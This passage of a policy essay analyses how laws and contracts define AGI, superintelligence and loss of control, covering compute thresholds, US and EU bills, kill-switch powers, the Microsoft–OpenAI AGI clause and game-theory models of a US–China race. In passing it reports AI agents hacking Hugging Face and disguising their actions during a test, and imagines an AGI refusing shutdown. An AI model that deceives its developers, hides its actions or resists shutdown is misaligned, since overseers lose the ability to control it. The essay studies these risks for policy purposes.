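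The definition also leaves out control. If engineers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, it would still be illegal, whereas Tegmark's rule would let them sell it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for some years, but he opposes a permanent ban. A ban that ends when people can control the technology needs a test of control, which nobody has. A permanent ban needs no such test, but it would stay in force even after someone had solved the control problem.

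The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists examples such as a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists other criteria, including speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down.

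Evaluators can already test for most of these, which is an advantage over testing for superintelligence, but today's models have some of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection, and it's clearly right about deception, because any chatbot that can play a liar in a story has the capacity to deceive. Evaluators could test nearly as well for a narrower version, such as "deceives its developer about its own actions during real work", and it would catch far fewer harmless products. The sponsors might answer that they do want to stop some current systems. That position is coherent, but they shouldn't call a law against current systems a ban on superintelligence.

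The bill is still in committee. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

### Counting computation

Lawmakers who want something they can measure usually choose the amount of computation that went into training. For a standard language model, a rough formula is

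training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words or word-pieces in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion word-pieces would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer can work this out before training starts, so computation does very well on the first test.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
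|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties on testing, security and reporting |
| **Sanders–Casar bill** | 10²⁵ | Development pauses until a federal review process exists |
| **California's SB 53** | 10²⁶ | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** | 10²⁶ | Developers must take part in federal testing |
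| **Aguirre's caps** | 10²⁷ to train, or 10²⁰ per second to run | Nobody may build or run the system |

The figure for the Sanders–Casar bill comes from Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

Better algorithms erode all of these thresholds, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, the amount needed after t months would be

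computation needed = original amount × 2^(−t/8)

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. By December 2026, 28 months later, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations then would need about 9 × 10²³, less than a tenth as many. The estimate is uncertain. With a halving time of 14 months, the requirement would have fallen to a quarter, and with one of five months, to about a fiftieth. But even at the slowest rate, developers can now stay well below the Act's compute threshold while building systems that would have exceeded it when the Act came into force.

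Developers can also stay under a threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by letting a model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Neither method makes the resulting system safer. A huge training run is harder to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

The weakest part of a computation threshold is its link to harm. A huge model might only translate, while a small one trained on data about viruses could be dangerous. The EU Act allows for this by treating the threshold as a presumption. A company can argue that its large model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller one that does. Regulators can therefore use computation to decide which models to examine first, then correct any misclassifications.

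Legal thresholds and definitions also need to be adjustable. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new Act. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. At Epoch's central estimate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by about 65% during a one-year delay.

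The caps Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* can't work as a presumption, because they prohibit whatever is above them. He limits running as well as training because a system that runs faster, or in more copies, is harder to oversee. The running cap, 10²⁰ operations per second, is roughly the peak output of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A computer working at that speed would reach the training cap of 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

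That is high enough for serious incidents to happen well below the cap. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July tests used a model that needs 2 trillion operations per word-piece and produced 100 word-pieces a second. Together they would have used 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a 400th of the cap. This doesn't refute the caps, which are aimed at superintelligence, but a government that relied on them alone would have missed the worst loss of control so far.

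Aguirre also proposes that developers of systems combining his three properties be liable for harm without proof of negligence. A victim could claim the full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Systems with fewer of the three properties would face milder rules.

A liability rule based on these categories leaves a court to classify the system after the harm, when there is more evidence, and only companies that cause harm have to pay. But developers would have a strong incentive to argue that their products lack one of the properties that define the category. Autonomy is the easiest to dispute, because adding an "approve" button nominally reduces it. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to enforce payment.

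### Laws that name loss of control

Some rules refer directly to loss of control rather than to a stand-in for it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, lists it among four risks that developers of the largest models must assess. The code defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Developers must assess the risk before release, but they set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so a company could honestly pass a weak test.

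California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, but most cases can be decided by whether anyone was killed or injured. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

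The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is at the other extreme. It lists seven conditions, any one of which puts an AI in a "loss-of-control scenario". They include subverting a shutdown mechanism, but also merely behaving contrary to instructions.

Applied to three cases, the definitions give very different results.

| Event | EU code | SB 53's loss-of-control clause | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
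| **A chatbot told to answer in French replies in English** | No | No | Yes |
| **OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face** | Probably | No, since no injury is known | Yes |
| **A grid AGI refuses to shut down but keeps the power on** | Yes | No, until someone gets hurt | Yes |

The bill's definition would be far too broad for a criminal law. It is more defensible in a testing programme, although officials would learn little about dangerous chatbots by counting every one that disobeys. SB 53 has the more serious gap, because people most need to hear about the grid AGI in the last row, and they need to hear about it while it is still harmless.

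SB 53 partly fills the gap with another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The clause applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. In July, some of OpenAI's agents disguised their actions during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the clause covers that incident.

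A better trigger would replace the injury requirement with a measure of how badly control failed. For example, a developer might have to report any case in which a system kept acting for more than an hour after someone tried to stop it, or gained access that its developer had deliberately withheld. The chatbot wouldn't qualify, but both of the other cases would. Companies could still avoid reporting by not checking for such failures, so the rule would also have to require monitoring.

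### "Safely and controllably"

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a draft data-centre bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) quotes it.

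The Statement needs both "safely" and "controllably" because an AGI can be controllable without being safe, like the one that obeyed a vengeful president, and perhaps safe without being controllable. It would keep the ban in place for a superintelligence that met only one of these conditions, which makes it stricter than a rule that required only alignment or only an off switch.

It is much less clear how anyone would know that the condition had been met. If a government required 80% of 1,000 surveyed researchers to agree, the result would depend heavily on whether it chose cryptographers, philosophers or employees of AI companies, and both sides would argue over whom to include. Scientists could also agree about control and be wrong.

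Still, governments rely on expert judgement when they approve drugs, and they specify who sits on the committee and what evidence it must review. The Statement specifies neither, which is reasonable for a one-sentence petition. Anyone who wants to turn it into law will have to specify both, and will then lack a good test for control, which is also a problem for Tegmark's rule.

### Rules that depend on autonomy

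US law and the EU AI Act both count recommendations among an AI system's outputs, so a tool that only gives advice is AI under both. Neither law has a separate category for agents. Writers of new rules are tempted to add one and to regulate more autonomous systems more strictly.

A system can drop to a lower level of autonomy without becoming safer. Suppose a law on medical agents exempts any system whose prescriptions a nurse approves. A hospital gives one nurse 300 prescriptions an hour to approve, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The system is now legally a tool, but its mistakes reach nearly as many patients as before.

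Something like this has already happened with simpler software. A New York City law requires employers to publish bias audits of hiring software, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from 18. Many of the others may have used no such software, but outsiders can't tell, because the law lets employers decide whether their software plays a big enough part to count.

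European data protection law had a similar weakness. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank makes the final decision.

That principle would work for agents too, if inspectors could measure it. They could mix obviously wrong prescriptions into the nurse's queue and count how many she stopped, much as airports test staff by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. If she caught 19 out of 20, her approval would be a meaningful check, but if she caught only two, the law should treat the system as an agent. This takes more effort than checking for a button, but a hospital could pass only by supervising the system.

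### A legal power to stop agents

A government could also focus less on classifying agents and more on making sure that somebody can stop them. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department could have dangerous systems disconnected, modified or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

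Such powers do well on two of the tests. They respond to what a system does, so a developer can't escape them by relabelling the system, and they're aimed at the harm itself. They also make clear who has authority to act, which could save hours in an emergency.

But the order has to come in time, and the July attack suggests that it may not. OpenAI was able to stop its agents throughout, so it would have met the main duty in Lieu's bill, but it didn't know that it needed to stop them. A government minister would have known even less. A power to stop agents therefore depends on good incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

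A shutdown order to a company does not affect copies of the model elsewhere, and a minister may hesitate to sign such an order for an agent the country depends on.

Some bills leave it to companies to stop their AI from causing harm, and make them pay if they fail. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would let victims of hacking by an AI agent sue the agent's operator and developer. Under the act, Hugging Face would have had to prove only that OpenAI's agents had hacked it, not that they were AGIs or that anyone had lost control of them.

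### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, a good deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI. Microsoft first invested in the company in 2019, and its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The idea was that a technology meant to benefit all of humanity shouldn't belong to one investor.

The arrangement failed the second test badly. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the judge stood to gain from declaring that AGI had been reached. That declaration would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models.

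The companies first addressed this problem with a profit threshold. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profit is much easier to check than cognitive ability, but it has almost nothing to do with AGI or control. A company could earn $100 billion from an advertising tool that isn't AGI, or build an AGI and lose money on it.

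In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with it once the panel confirmed the declaration. This was a clear improvement on their earlier arrangement, since neither company could decide alone. The panel would still have had to settle what AGI means, and billions of dollars would have depended on its answer.

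In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology makes. Both companies had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to get the definition of AGI right, but they found it easier to agree on a date. When Greg Brockman hinted in September that AGI was arriving, his remark therefore no longer threatened Microsoft's income.

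## Using the categories to reason about an AI race

Microsoft and OpenAI could replace a definition with a date in their contract because courts would enforce whatever they signed. No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each has to guess what the other will build and whether anyone will control it. In this section, "Tool AI" has Tegmark's meaning, AI that people can control, except in the discussion of what inspectors could check, which uses Karnofsky's meaning.

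### Amodei's entente and Tegmark's "suicide race"

In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would try to gain at least a temporary lead in powerful AI. In the passage that *The Hopium Wars* quotes, the coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

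His company, Anthropic, still makes the underlying argument. It wrote in May 2026 that the political system in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, so elected governments should have that responsibility.

Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he expects both sides to lose massively if either one builds AGI, because it will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If the West scales up quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners. He proposes instead that each country allow only controllable tools, out of self-interest and without a treaty. Once the United States and China had both done this, they could harmonise their standards and press other countries to follow.

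Tegmark notes that supporters of the entente agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they themselves won't lose control. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The Toda Peace Institute adds that the effects of a catastrophic failure of control would spread beyond the coalition's borders.

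### Slowing down while keeping the lead

Amodei has since dropped the part about scaling quickly. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

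His plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei still supports the rest of the entente strategy. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express), he opposes a slowdown by American companies alone and wants tighter controls on the chips that reach China. He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

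A wider US lead makes it easier for the United States to slow down but makes a deal less attractive to China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's slowdown plan a "Cold War playbook", and Trump rejected any slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*).

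### A two-country model

In the model below, two countries each choose between building AGI and staying with Tool AI. The payoffs are invented for illustration. We can use the model to help find the beliefs each strategy depends on, but not to decide what a government should do.

- Winning the race with an AGI that the winner controls is worth 1.
- Losing to a rival's controlled AGI is worth b.
- An uncontrolled AGI costs both countries L.
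- If both stay with tools, each gets t.

If both race, they have equal chances of winning, and control holds with probability p. The race is then worth this much to each of them:

p × (1 + b)/2 − (1 − p) × L

Both prefer tools to a joint race unless

p > (t + L) / ((1 + b)/2 + L)

Suppose b = 0 and t = 0.4. If losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good (L = 10), a race is worthwhile for the countries only if p is above 10.4/10.5, or about 0.99. If losing control is as bad as winning is good (L = 1), p must be above 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93.

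The result depends on the value of tools as well as on the danger. Even with perfect control, a joint race is worth only 0.5 to each country, because each loses half the time. If tools are worth more than that, the race isn't justified even when control is certain. If tools are worth only 0.1, the thresholds fall to 0.96 and 0.73. Tegmark's case therefore depends on his claim that tools can do almost everything people want, unless he can show that control is very unlikely.

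The assumption of equal chances may also be wrong. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. On the crude assumption that their chances of winning are in the same proportion, the United States would win five races in six, and its thresholds would fall to 0.96 for L = 10 and 0.76 for L = 1. China would prefer that both countries stay with tools, however good the control was.

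A country that prefers tools to a joint race might still break a promise to stay with tools. If its rival holds back, racing alone gives it p − (1 − p) × L, which is more than t when p is above (t + L)/(1 + L). This gives three ranges of p.

| What the two countries want | Range of p if L = 10 | Range of p if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools, as long as the other keeps to them** | Below 94.5% | Below 70% |
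| **Tools for both, but each would gain by racing alone** | 94.5% to 99% | 70% to 93% |
| **A race** | Above 99% | Above 93% |

Game theorists call the first situation a trust dilemma and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Tegmark's appeal to self-interest works in the first if each country expects the other to hold back. In the second, someone has to enforce the agreement. The temptation to race alone is probably stronger than the table shows, because a country without a competitor has more time to work on control.

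### If the rival races anyway

Now suppose the rival builds AGI whatever happens. With b = 0, L = 10 and p = 0.9, a country that stays out gets −1, because it gains nothing if control holds and loses 10 if control fails. If it joins and p doesn't change, it gets 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, so joining is better.

But a second racer might make both countries hurry. If joining lowers the chance of control from p to p′, it pays only when

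p′/p > (b + L) / ((1 + b)/2 + L)

For b = 0 and L = 10, the right-hand side is 10/10.5, or about 0.95. Joining is therefore worthwhile unless it cuts the chance of control by more than about 5%, for example from 90% to below 86%. With L = 1, joining is worthwhile unless it cuts that chance by more than a third.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, sets out to explain why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. In this model it can work, but only for someone who thinks losing control is far worse than losing the race and that competition makes control noticeably harder. Tegmark believes both.

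A commenter on The Hopium Wars thought the crux was whether loss of control is a bigger danger than authoritarian rule that lasts more or less forever. Suppose an official thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as losing control, so b = −5 and L = 10 in the model. A joint race is then worse than tools at any value of p, which makes an agreement more attractive. But if the rival races anyway, joining becomes the better choice unless it cuts the chance of control by more than 37.5%. So fear of China is a reason to want an agreement and also a reason to race if there isn't one. This is close to Amodei's position, and it means that much depends on whether either side can trust the other.

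### Three published analyses

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how competition erodes safety. Each team has a level of skill and chooses its precautions, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, it can afford precautions of

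s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) takes precautions of only 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.25, the same lead allows precautions of 0.8. The formula supports Amodei's wish for a large lead, but it is also a reason to avoid making an enemy of China. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, complains that he is making an enemy of China by calling it a "grave danger".

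The model assumes that every precaution slows development. This overstates the slowdown from some precautions, such as the monitors that OpenAI had left switched off in July. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as the number of teams increases and as teams learn more about each other's abilities.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumption used to justify a race to superintelligence also gives reasons against racing. The assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. The system's abilities would also have to grow extremely fast, which is when control is hardest. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

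They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the way that fits their argument, are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind. If q is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is better when

10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above 1/9, so just over 11% confidence is enough. But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a country would need more than 50% confidence, and if it were 10 or more, no level of confidence would be enough. A president who expects a quick and clean victory would put it far above 2. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt such a victory, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

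*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of trust to restrain countries in an AI race. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would prohibit, and because a treaty that nobody can verify is "toothless". It also rejects an American project to monopolise superintelligence, since China wouldn't wait for it to succeed. It expects "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any country that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. To keep this stable, countries would announce what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities.

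In the two-country model, sabotage matters most in the middle row of the table. With L = 10 and p = 0.97, racing alone is worth 0.67 and tools are worth 0.4. If sabotage left the racer with nothing, a chance of sabotage just over 40% would deter it. But if sabotage destroyed only the AGI project and left the country its tools, the country would lose little by racing and could keep trying. An attack that does wider damage is a stronger deterrent, but it is also more likely to start a war. Katzke and Futerman count such attacks among the dangers of a race.

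Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in a race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In the two-country model with t = 0.4 and b = 0, L would have to be about 33,000 to make the countries that cautious about a joint race. Someone might choose such a high figure if they counted all future generations, but not if they looked only as far as the next election.

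### What a promise to build only tools is worth

The trust an agreement needs depends on how likely the countries think they are to keep control. In the earlier two-country model, with L = 10, t = 0.4 and b = 0, if both countries put p at 0.9, each should hold back only if it is at least 47% confident that the other will. If they put p at 0.5, 5% is enough, because racing looks very bad whatever the other does. Leaders who are optimistic about control therefore need much better inspections to justify holding back.

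The inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose a country starts out 30% confident that its rival is keeping the agreement, and inspectors would detect a secret AGI project 60% of the time. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52

That is enough for a country that puts p at 0.9, although the inspectors miss four violations in ten. But if the inspectors can examine the rival's system and still can't tell whether it is a tool, they will give the same report whether or not the rival has broken its promise. The country's confidence then stays at 30% and it races, even if both countries have built only tools.

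Both meanings of "tool" make this likely. If the agreement allows only AI that gives advice, an inspector can check that a system has no power to act, but after the inspector leaves, an engineer could add the short loop that turns it into an agent. If the agreement allows any AI that people control, the inspector needs a way to test for control, which nobody has. A government might break the promise without knowing it. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to raise the alarm about its own agents, so in June 2026 the United States could have sincerely declared that the agents were under control.

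Sabotage has the same weakness. A country that can't tell whether a rival is trying to build superintelligence or training a large commercial model may attack the wrong data centre or wait too long.

### What inspectors could check

The best proposals rely on things that inspectors can see, rather than on whether a system is a tool. Katzke and Futerman would combine satellite images of data centres with whistleblowers, outside auditors and security features on the chips. They draw on the finding that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance can also reveal enough to threaten a country's security. They also draw on the finding that arms control works best when people can easily distinguish the military technology from the civilian version, and when little else depends on that technology.

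Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails both tests, but they think a superintelligence project would pass, since it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on it. That was more plausible in 2024, because the companies closest to superintelligence now sell their most capable models to ordinary businesses, and the first superintelligence may be the next version of one of those products. They also acknowledge that inspections would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computation.

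Chips are easier to track than software. Hendrycks and colleagues propose features that report each chip's location, and Keep The Future Human calls for an American "Apollo project" to develop chip security and mathematical proofs that an AI has a working off switch. An inspector could check such a proof without trusting the country that supplied it. But a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is running, and a proof about one program doesn't cover another that the country keeps hidden.

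Amodei's embedded evaluators would see much more. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could check whether a company follows the training practices it claims to. Embedding evaluators is probably the best way to verify a pledge between American companies. It is much harder between rival countries, because a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic would also learn how to build its models. Evaluators also couldn't vouch for a laboratory they had never heard of. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology for parties that don't trust each other, although they aren't certain that slowing AI down is worth it.

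Until that technology exists, narrower promises may be easier to keep. Amodei would start with a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, and might later add a "speed limit" on how fast AI improves itself. The United States and China set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that nobody should delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. None of these promises requires anyone to decide whether a system is a tool or an AGI. The speed limit would still need inspectors inside the laboratories, and they would learn which country was ahead. If *Racing to the precipice* is right that such knowledge makes a race more dangerous, the inspectors should report only whether each country has kept to the limit.
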